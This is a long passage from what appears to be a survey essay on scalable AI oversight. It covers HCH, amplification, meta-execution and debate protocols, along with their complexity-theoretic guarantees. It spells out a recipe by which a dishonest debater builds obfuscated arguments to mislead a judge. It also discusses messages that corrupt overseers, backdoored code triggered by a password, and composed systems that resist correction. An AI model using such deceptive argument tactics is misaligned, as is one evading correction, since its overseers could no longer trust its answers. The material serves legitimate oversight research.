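The polynomial-time program is also an odd model of a person. As another reader pointed out, people can solve small instances of very hard problems by hand, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers that way, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, whereas a person has a fixed amount of both.

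### Replacing the people with language models

In practice, most members of the tree would be language models, which use a neural network design called the transformer. According to earlier results described in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. If standard conjectures hold, such a transformer can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one junction to another.

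The limit disappears if the model can write intermediate steps (a chain of thought) and read them back. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that each written step can carry out one step of a Turing machine. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, under some idealizations of attention and normalization. With unlimited steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

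The number of steps always matters. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable bound r(n) of at least n, where n is the input's length, and any ε > 0,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

Here CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve in on the order of r(n) steps. So transformers can solve some problems in about $n^{1.01}$ steps that they can't solve in about n. No fixed length of reasoning is enough for every problem, even with ideal weights.

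Researchers have also asked whether one fixed model can do all this, or whether longer inputs require new models. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a single small transformer can run any program described in its prompt, using its context window (the text it can read at once) as the program's memory. But *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one fixed model with the position codes and rounding errors of an ordinary transformer cannot handle inputs of every length, even for arithmetic. In the sums 1 + 1 + 1 + …, every extra term changes the answer, but the position codes eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the model must get some sums wrong. An agent that combines such models with external memory and simple tools does not have this limit.

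*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies the closest formal relative of HCH, a language model that can pass a subtask to a fresh copy of itself. The copy works in its own context and returns only its answer. If the context size S is at least the length of the input, this recursive model can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S. A model with a single context of the same size can solve only problems that need memory on the order of S, even if it regularly summarizes and deletes its notes.

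Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on searches through 4×4 Go positions, and it handled longer searches with recursion than with an ordinary chain of thought. Their theorem has the same weakness as Hubinger's, since the calls may have to be nested exponentially deep and the model may answer the same subquestion repeatedly.

### Running a program without understanding it

Under all of these theorems, a problem counts as solved when the output is correct. Suppose a team calculates a neural network's stock market forecast by hand and gets 0.62. Like the universal computer that reproduces flawed designs, the team has the output without knowing the facts behind it. The team also has no reason to trust the number unless somebody has compared the network's earlier forecasts with what happened.

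The work would also take far too long. If the forecast requires a trillion multiplications and each takes ten seconds by hand, finishing it would take more than 300,000 years of continuous labour, far beyond the modest slowdown Christiano hopes for.

Le and colleagues mention a related difficulty with transformers. They find no clean way to define what it means for one transformer to read a description of another and simulate it, because a transformer consists of layers and learned weights rather than a short table of rules. One can always describe the other network's arithmetic as a Turing machine program and run that, but this again yields only the outputs.

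### Four kinds of reasoning an overseer would have to match

In an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano looks for computations that HCH might fail to dominate. In most of his examples, the computation, C, searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly predicts the answers to a set of historical questions. C then uses f on new questions. The overseer can see the historical data and asks what a good Bayesian, who starts with probabilities for hypotheses and updates them on evidence, would conclude from it.

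#### Deduction

Suppose f draws conclusions from a few axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the deductions and check how well the axioms explain the data. For example, let HCH start by giving the axiom about Bob a probability of one in a thousand, because a search could have produced a thousand equally plausible ones. In twenty past hands the axiom predicts correctly whether Bob was bluffing. If each correct prediction has a probability of 90% given the axiom and 50% otherwise, the evidence multiplies the odds by

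$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{20} \approx 127{,}000$$

The axiom is now about 99% likely to be true. HCH can then work through the next hand exactly as f does and reach the same beliefs. This is the most convincing of Christiano's cases, because people can state the axioms and follow every step.

#### Physical modelling

Suppose f simulates a situation atom by atom and reads the answer off the final state. HCH can use the same method as before to confirm that the physics is accurate. But if the simulation contains people, as in the earlier simulated room, HCH must also work out what they are doing from their atoms.

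A Bayesian would look for a bridging hypothesis, a rule connecting arrangements of atoms to facts such as "Alice is smiling". A rule gains probability if it explains facts that the physics alone does not, or if the scenes it describes fit what we already know about people. Christiano hopes that finding this rule is not much harder than finding the physics was, because f had to answer ordinary questions about the world and so must already contain part of the connection. However, f needs only the part that its training questions tested. If none of them concerned lying, f may have no rule for recognizing a lie, and HCH would have to find one itself.

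#### An alien method

People already understand deduction and simulation. To see what happens with a method they don't understand, Christiano invents one. Here f always answers the same kind of question, such as whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a matrix A with a row and a column for each of many yes-or-no facts X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on, where X(0) is the fact to forecast. The entry A(i, j) plays the role of the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true, so f imposes conditions that real probabilities would meet:

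- Where the context settles that X(i) is true, the entries A(i, j) and A(j, j) must be equal.
- Where X(i) and X(j) jointly guarantee X(k), the entry A(i, j) can be no larger than A(i, k).
- The matrix is positive semidefinite, because no weighted sum of the facts can have a negative expected square.

Of all the matrices that meet these conditions, f chooses the one with the largest determinant and outputs A(0, 0) as its forecast.

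A small case shows why this might work. Let one row stand for something certain and the other two for facts with probabilities p and q, and let r be the probability that both are true. Then

$$\det A = p(1-p)\,q(1-q) - (r - pq)^2$$

This is largest when p and q are both one half and r = pq. So f gives each fact a probability of one half, independent of the others, unless a condition requires otherwise.

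Christiano doesn't want the overseer's success to depend on an explanation like this. Finding the explanation may be harder than finding f, and an explanation that people can follow may be much longer than f. Many methods that work well may have no such explanation. So the overseer has to learn from f's track record that f can be trusted.

A Bayesian can easily learn that f's market forecasts are good. But the matrix has many other entries, one of which might amount to a belief that a certain bank is about to fail. To dominate C, the overseer must discover which fact each row represents and whether to believe the numbers. Christiano compares two hypotheses that a Bayesian could form about a proposed matching of rows to facts. The first is that maximizing the determinant under these conditions happens to give good forecasts. The second is that the world tends to be as matrices with large determinants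 describe it. The second explains both why the conditions fit known facts and why the forecasts come true, so it may be simpler than two separate explanations. A Bayesian who accepts it will also believe the entry about the bank.

Christiano calls this discussion speculative. He hopes that the second hypothesis turns out simpler exactly when people would accept it on reflection, but he gives no proof and has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that covers the case. HCH also differs from the ideal Bayesian, who considers every possible matching of rows to facts. HCH has to find the right one through questions that people can ask and answer.

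#### Processes that design other processes

People sometimes trust a method before it has a track record. For example, a mathematician might write a program that searches for proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker. People can trust its theorems without first testing the program on many cases. Similarly, an AI model might find a new strategy by reasoning and adopt it with little testing, which leaves the overseer with little data to learn from.

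Suppose a process f designs a new process g. Outsiders trust g because they trust f, and f trusts g. An overseer that dominates f knows whatever f knows about why g should work, which gives it a better starting point for g. Christiano is fairly optimistic about this case and worries much more about opaque methods that simply work. But his argument assumes that the overseer already dominates f, so it does not help if f is as alien as the matrix method. He also leaves open how the overhead adds up if g designs another process, and so on for many generations.

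### Keeping each piece safe

A clever enough argument might convince a person to sabotage the group, and an overseer that reads whatever it receives could encounter one. Christiano calls such a message an attack and distinguishes it from random failure, for which he proposes a different remedy.

Random failures add up. If ten copies each make one decision and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. Reliability amplification reduces this risk by having three copies discuss each decision, propose actions and vote. At best, this cuts a failure rate of ε to about 3ε², so 1% becomes 0.03%. Voting is harder here than in ordinary fault-tolerant computing, where all the working machines produce the same answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with good answers can't agree on which to choose, the failure rate stays at 1%.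 The vote also fails if the one bad copy is much more capable than the others and can steer their discussion.

Voting, like the three checks in filtered-HCH, doesn't help against a message that corrupts every copy. Security amplification is meant to make such messages harder to find. Christiano's method for this is meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. Each message contains a little text and some pointers to other messages or copies. A copy can open a pointer, create a new copy, send it a question, or reply and stop. Each view or message uses one unit of a budget, which might start at a billion, and a copy that asks a question has to give the recipient part of its budget.

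For instance, when the copies read a sentence, one copy sees only that there is a list of words. Other copies each see one word and answer questions about it. Suppose people fail whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker who sends the phrase won't trigger the failure, because no copy reads all three words together. The attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this difficult by choosing their wording partly at random.

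*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a working system with a similar design, built to handle long inputs rather than to resist attacks. The system stores the input outside the model's context. The model opens pieces of the input and can pass them to further model calls. One model, Qwen3-Coder, used these calls to interpret a long input line by line. Without them, it had to rely on keyword searches.

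Meta-execution increases security only if the pieces really are simpler than the whole. To make this precise, Christiano imagines a person generating questions at random by various strategies. Half the time, the person generates a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, the complexity of Q is

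$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, k is measured in bits, and a query with a one-in-a-million chance of coming up has a complexity of about 20. Now let Q′ be a subquery that could come from any of several larger queries $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$, each of which has N subqueries. Then

$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

because the process takes this route half the time and then picks one of N subqueries. So Q′ is simpler than all of the larger queries if none of them accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their total probability. For N = 16, the limit is 1/32. Someone who sees only Q′ then faces at least as much uncertainty as in a choice among 32 equally likely originals, so the subquery must leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from.

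"When did this event happen?" is a good subquery in this sense because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or thousands of other topics. A subquery that quotes the original argument in full and asks whether it is convincing is no safer to read than the original, because it leaves nothing out.

If each split makes queries simpler, the process ends with basic queries that nobody can usefully split further. The plan works if these are all simpler than the simplest attack on a person. By Christiano's estimate, it seems feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million random queries. Someone who makes up a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce 2 million. If they look for attacks, he expects they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

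He would feel fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random queries contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming this for $10^{30}$. He does not know where between these numbers attacks would begin to appear. In bits, the range is about 27 to 100. The low end is very restrictive, since a vocabulary of one hundred words already allows $10^8$ four-word sequences.

These figures are one researcher's intuitions, and Christiano is sure that his measure of complexity is not the right one. He later added that meta-execution alone cannot provide security amplification, though he still found the basic approach plausible. An attack may also still work however the reasoning is split up. For example, an argument might convince people, and still convince them when they examine step by step why it did, and so on at every level. Christiano has trouble thinking of a plainly wrong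 argument like this, but he doesn't rule one out.

A group can be unsafe even if each of its members is safe. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants and another asks which action would best achieve it. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they produce a system that pursues its guess about the user's goals and may not accept correction. To avoid this, the people in the system would have to understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous, which Christiano considers an unsolved theoretical problem.

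### What an overseer limited to simple queries loses

Some human abilities do not split into parts. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave translation as an example. A bilingual person has learned from thousands of examples how French corresponds to English, but can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and noticing what it means. Under meta-execution, no translator sees the whole sentence. The French "j'ai le cafard" means "I'm feeling low", but translated word by word it becomes "I have the cockroach". After enough rounds of splitting, the system may retain none of the translator's knowledge of French, so that it can only suggest consulting a dictionary.

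Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to split tasks anyway, which leaves an "impoverished" overseer that can answer only the billion or so most common queries. He argues that the important question is whether many copies of this overseer could still work out anything in principle. If so, the system can relearn French from the outside world by studying texts or asking translators, and can train a model on what it learns. The answers to the simple queries would then be a small core from which all other reasoning could be built. Finding such a core explicitly would also make the system much easier to verify. He thinks that if amplification works, there is about an even chance that it will use a core people understand rather than a messy one learned from human behaviour.

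But nobody has shown that a small core exists. The universality of Turing machines doesn't settle the question, because a table of rules for moving symbols is also a small core, and people can follow it without learning any French. The system would also have to decide which outside sources to trust. A translator's reply is a new input that might contain an attack, so reintroducing human expertise restores part of the risk that the splitting removed.

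*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) discusses a similar problem posed by mathematical intuition. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was once asked a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the puzzle is to find that house's number and n. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved every version of the puzzle. He explained that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and then the answer came to him.

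Anyone can check that house 204 on a street of 288 solves the original puzzle, because the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. Other mathematicians have likewise proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results. So explicit, step-by-step reasoning seems to be enough to verify his work. The post's author doubts that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind the work, and therefore doubts that HCH could dominate an AI theorem prover that thought as Ramanujan did.

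If nearly all of the prover's past claims turned out to be true, HCH can believe its next claim before anyone has proved it. But the prover may also have strong intuitions that it never states about which unproven statements are likely to be true, or which kinds of proof will fail. To learn these, HCH would have to interpret the prover's internal reasoning, as it would with the other entries of the alien matrix.

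One reader replied that HCH could reverse-engineer the prover and then reason in the same way, but saw no reason to expect this to be quick. Christiano hopes that a constant multiple of the prover's computation will be enough, but understanding an opaque algorithm could take far more. It might even require new theory, for example about how confident one should be in unproved mathematical claims.

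The same reader found the plan as a whole odd, because an overseer who understands everything a model does during training is in effect programming it by hand, through very many small nudges. The overseer could presumably write the program much faster by ordinary methods. So either machine learning matters less to amplification than it appears to, or the overseer will have to oversee the model without understanding everything it does.

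A less demanding option is for HCH to treat as suspect any computation it can't understand within the budget. Like the cautious overseer described earlier, it would then reject the prover's best work along with anything malicious. The reader who raised this option did not think Christiano was arguing for it.

Another reader in the same discussion doubted that Ramanujan's thinking was so unusual, and argued that if HCH can imitate the best living mathematicians, it should be able to imitate him too. This may be right about Ramanujan, but an AI prover might not think like any mathematician. The argument also works only if the people in HCH can look at a whole problem and use their intuition. An overseer restricted to simple queries for security can't do that.

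## What has been proved about debate protocols

Universality compares everything an overseer knows with everything a model knows, and the case for it is still informal. Theorems about debate are narrower. They show which yes-or-no questions a weak judge can settle, given exact assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the arguments.

### Optimal play before a weak judge

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. If H has to answer a question q alone, it can settle only problems in P. If Alice may first show H some evidence x, H can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when

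$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom a debate between perfect players gives the right answer.

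Suppose the question is how many prime numbers have at most 1,000 binary digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about a thousand rounds the disputed range contains a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice's original total was correct, Bob has no winning reply. The judge does about a thousand additions and subtractions and one primality test to settle a question about roughly $10^{301}$ numbers.

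According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), any problem that an efficient debate can decide also has a debate in which the judge makes only on the order of log n queries to the transcript instead of reading all of it. Here n is the length of the question, so for a question a million bits long, log n is about 20.

The debaters would need to do more computation than any computer could. To know which half is wrong, Bob needs the right count for each half, and the best known algorithm takes on the order of $2^{500}$ steps for the full range. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows only that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the method.

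Debate has an advantage over a single prover when the judge is a person. Nobody can write human judgment as a formula, so theorists model it as an oracle, a function that the judge and debaters can query but not inspect. In ordinary complexity theory, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE statement. Chen and colleagues point out that the proof of this result fails when the computation can query an oracle, while the debate theorem still holds. This is the main theoretical reason for having a second debater.

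### Errors that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people played the debaters and judges. Many of the debates were about physics problems, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string would behave. Dishonest debaters first won by being evasive or ambiguous, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One of the new rules was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know where the debate has gone since. A debater who meant to settle on a convenient meaning later now risks contradicting the copy. (In theory, cross-examination also extends optimal debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.)

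One tactic survived all the changes. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error in it, such that neither side knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and give a recipe for it:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
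3. Make sure that the subclaim would help your case if it were accepted, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that it is true and that it supports your answer, then repeat.

After ten repetitions with a wrong answer, about five of the subclaims will be false, and the debater can assume all of them. The debater never had to find out which ones were false, so the opponent has nothing to expose in what the debater knows.

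RSA-2048, the product of two large primes, is again a simple example. The honest debater argues that the number is composite because it fails a primality test, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows how to compute. The dishonest debater can then claim that the proof of the primality test also contains an error that is hard to locate. When the judge checks steps of the two arguments, those in the honest one are always right, but those in the dishonest one are almost always right too.

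Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and these arguments looked no different from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. In two examples, the honest debater had written out less than half of the argument after around 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side.

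Requiring debaters to give their real reasons would not solve this. An expert may be right to have 90% confidence in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check. The honest debater then has to build an argument that has little to do with how the expert reached the answer, and the expert's instincts may not help to find errors in it.

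Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. In complexity terms, debaters in P let the judge decide only problems in MA, the class of problems with short proofs that a fast randomized checker can verify. They thought an argument could be trusted only if checking randomly chosen steps would expose a flaw. This requires an argument that is either small enough to search or stays correct unless it has many flaws. Later protocols have used both conditions.

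### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the argument to be short enough to write out in full. Their protocol starts with instructions for answering the question, which consult human judgment where necessary. Alice writes down every step as she follows them. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

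If an argument has a million steps, Alice and Bob each have to do somewhat more than a million steps of work, but the number of questions for human judges stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation doesn't work because Bob can go through all the steps in turn. A debater who claimed that RSA-2048 had no factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor and would never finish.

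Bob must know which steps a person would reject. The theorem gives both debaters access to the human-judgment oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this access as a model's learned ability to predict what people would say, so only the judge's queries take real people's time. They acknowledge that this interpretation may overestimate the models' accuracy.

People also disagree, so a more realistic oracle gives each answer with some probability. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions are to collect the existing trials, drop those with clear flaws and combine the rest. Alice drops one trial and states that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges this, the organizers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The protocol must also stop Alice from choosing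 convenient outcomes for the random steps, because a series of individually plausible outcomes could lead to a very unlikely result. Alice and Bob therefore each contribute a random number at every step, and their sum decides the outcome, so neither can control it alone.

This version also assumes that the instructions are K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The judge needs on the order of $K^2$ human judgments, so the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

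For a contract in which all of 10,000 passages must be acceptable, K is about 10,000, because a one-in-10,000 doubt about each passage leaves the whole contract with only a 37% chance of being acceptable. The bound is then on the order of 100 million judgments, which is more work than reading the contract. The constants are also large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment, although a version the team checked by computer uses different constants.

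A larger difficulty is that the argument must be short enough for the models to write down, and people must be able to judge each step. For a big software change, the coding model would have to document how and why every part works and answer every plausible criticism. Debate was originally attractive because two models could focus on one part of an argument without anyone having written out the whole argument.

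### Probabilities in place of answers

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back recursion, in which the debate narrows to one subclaim at a time. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged and states whether his probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and so on for d rounds, with human judgment deciding the last. This lets Bob report that an obfuscated argument contains an error he can't locate.

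For example, suppose Alice claims that x is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can tell from a quick test that x is composite. If he has no idea where the smaller factor is, he reports that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, even though they cannot all be true. To earn a reward, Alice must find a range for which 90% is noticeably wrong, but she knows no more about the factors than Bob does.

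Bob has to say how the errors are related. If he treated the ten claims as independent, the probability that all of them are true would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Alice could then win a reward by pointing out that this contradicts his certainty that x is composite.

Bob's probabilities don't have to be accurate. They only have to be good enough that Alice, on average over many questions, can't tell them from the truth. The proof constructs such a Bob by repeatedly testing which errors Alice can detect and correcting for them. If n is the length of the question and η is the small advantage that Alice may keep, Bob needs a circuit of size on the order of

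$$\frac{q\, 2^{3q}\, n\, d^2}{\eta^2}$$

that can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. This is a reasonable cost only if each claim splits into a few subclaims. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 512 for q = 3, but about $10^{89}$ for q = 99.

If Bob can express doubt, a dishonest Bob can attack a true claim by casting a little doubt on each of its many subclaims, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An earlier preprint used the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of its probability on its own, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found the mistake, and a July 2026 version corrects it.

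The corrected theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater can defend a true claim. If Alice can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable, her expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however much computing power Bob has. Soundness means that she can't gain by lying. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of the size given above who keeps her average payoff to at most $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus η. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable, so an honest Alice can lose if her argument is unstable, but a dishonest Alice still can't win on average.

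These guarantees are weaker than they may appear. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256, so Bob must be accurate enough to keep η well below that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. For ε = 0.1%, this probability is 99.5%, but the result requires that, for all but about four questions in a million, Alice has a stable argument that she can fully answer. Up to 0.5% of answers may still be wrong, and they could all be about the same topic.

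### Rejecting arguments that a few errors could overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition, proves a guarantee for each individual question, and gives Bob a simpler task.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Alice claims that the assumption is justified and lists 66 papers. Bob picks one of them at random, and the debate continues about that paper. If Alice's claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support the assumption, so she has misreported at least 66 − 49 = 17 of the papers she listed. Bob picks one of these with probability at least 17/66, or about 0.26. Li and colleagues round this to a quarter and call its inverse ρ, so ρ = 4.

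The claim about a single paper might in turn rest on 99 smaller claims, of which Alice lists 66 as true, and so on for three levels, until a person judges the last claim directly. If Alice's original claim is false, each of Bob's choices has at least a one-in-four chance of leading to another false claim. One run of the debate therefore exposes her with probability at least

$$\rho^{-d} = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{64}$$

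and $\rho^d = 64$ shows roughly how many runs are necessary. Checking everything would mean judging $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims. To expose a false claim with 99% probability, 293 runs are enough, and each ends with one human judgment.

Alice gains nothing by hiding the errors from herself as well as from Bob. Bob chooses at random, so he doesn't need to know which papers she has misreported. He only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers.

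If Alice lists only 50 of the 99 papers, a single misreported paper is enough to make her claim false. A random check would find it once in 50 tries, and over three levels once in 125,000. The protocol lets Bob object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption. When the limit on ρ is 4, she needs at least 66 papers. With 65, 16 errors would overturn the majority, and 65/16 is slightly more than 4. A higher limit accepts narrower majorities but needs more runs:

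| Alice's claim about 99 papers | Errors that would overturn it | Lowest whole-number limit ρ that accepts it | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 listed | 17 | 4 | 64 |
| A majority, with 55 listed | 6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A majority, with 50 listed | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 support the assumption | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Most conclusions depend more on some subclaims than on others. Li and colleagues cover the general case with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs. Each subclaim i gets a weight $t_i \ge 0$. The weights are chosen to have the smallest possible sum, ρ, such that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Bob picks subclaim i with probability $t_i/\rho$, so if errors make the conclusion false, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one of them.

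The best weights for the 66 papers are 1/17 each, which add up to 66/17. If the conclusion also requires a certain dataset to be genuine, an error about the dataset alone would overturn the conclusion, so the dataset needs a weight of 1. The sum rises to about 4.9, so Bob checks the dataset about 20% of the time and any particular paper about 1% of the time.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, whatever Bob does. If Alice's answer is wrong, an honest Bob exposes her with high probability after enough runs, however she plays. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to predict how the other will play. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

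The stability condition excludes many claims that matter for safety. To show that a contract of 10,000 passages contains a harmful clause, Alice needs only one passage, so ρ = 1. If she goes passage by passage to show that it contains none, she has to be right about all 10,000, so ρ = 10,000. An honest Alice defending a harmless contract this way would lose under any practical limit, so she would need an argument in which many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running enough reliable tests that the code is probably right even if no single test is convincing. But code with a backdoor that responds to one secret password might pass every test.

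### Why better rules cannot remove the limit

Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do much better as long as human judgment remains a black box. They consider a checker who combines an honest Bob with the judge, sees the whole tree of subclaims, and can talk to Alice as much as necessary. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a checker who is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

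$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

queries to the human-judgment oracle. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 90% reliability, this comes to 52 queries. The bound applies to the particular tree in question, so it isn't just a statement about the hardest case.

The proof compares a world where Alice's claim is true with one where a set of human judgments is reversed and the claim is false. If the argument is sensitive, one can choose the reversed judgments so that a checker that makes few queries will probably miss all of them. A checker that misses them all gets the same answers in both worlds, so it can't distinguish between them.

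Bob's queries also count towards the bound. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the number of judgments by real people to one, even for a sensitive argument, but only because Bob has already predicted what people would say about every step. For the tree with 99 branches and three levels, that means nearly a million predictions. The theorem limits how much work the models can save. It also supports Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that an argument too large to search needs to be robust if the debaters have no better way of finding flaws than making queries.

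A result from cryptography gives a similar limit for a single prover. A succinct argument lets a prover convince a verifier that a computation is correct, with much less work for the verifier than rerunning it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove that no system of succinct arguments covers all computations that query a random oracle, whose answer to one question gives no information about its answer to any other. For any number of steps t, some t-step computation requires the verifier to make a number of queries that grows in proportion to t, so the verifier saves almost nothing. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power.

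The difficult cases are again those in which one wrong answer changes the result. However, human judgment has regularities that a random oracle lacks. For example, someone who finds a price clause unfair will probably find a slightly reworded copy unfair too. The impossibility result rules out a method that works for every possible oracle, but a method that uses these regularities might still exist. The bound for debate has a similar gap, because Bob might be able to use his own knowledge, or Alice's limited computing power, in ways that a black-box model leaves out. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt the classical methods, because doing so would require something like reading the code behind human judgment.

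### Doing without the second debater

Bob does much less in Li and colleagues' protocol than he did in 2018. He solves an optimization problem and makes random choices, neither of which requires knowledge of physics or statistics. This suggests that he might be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues' robust protocols remove him by having the judge check Alice's work directly.

In these protocols, Alice lists every question that her computation needed human judgment to answer, together with the answers. She then proves by standard cryptographic methods that her conclusion follows from a list very close to this one. The judge picks a few entries at random and asks people whether the answers are right. If the conclusion would stay the same despite errors in a small share of the entries, Alice can make it wrong only by falsifying more than that share, so the judge will probably find a false entry.

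Because later questions may depend on earlier answers, Alice could change the list after seeing what the judge wants to check. To prevent this, she has to commit to the list at the start by sending a short fingerprint of it. The most efficient version takes a constant number of messages, but it is secure only against a prover with realistic computing power. Other versions are also secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but they need more communication and more checks.

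The robustness condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every judgment gets the same weight. If a conclusion survives errors in any fraction ε of the judgments, its sensitivity is at most on the order of 1/ε. Li and colleagues' protocol can also handle arguments that depend more on some judgments than on others. It lets Alice develop the argument as the debate proceeds, whereas Chen and colleagues' protocol requires a description of the whole computation in advance.

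One suggestion is to make a computation robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgment more reliable, but it doesn't help with the harmless contract. If 100 people judge each of 10,000 passages, 51 wrong judgments about the same passage, out of a million in total, are still enough to reverse the result.

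Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for sensitive computations, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a lie about one value affects nearly all the others, and the judge needs only one query. Anyone can convert a fixed database into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgment has a comparable structure. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

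### What the theorems assume about knowledge

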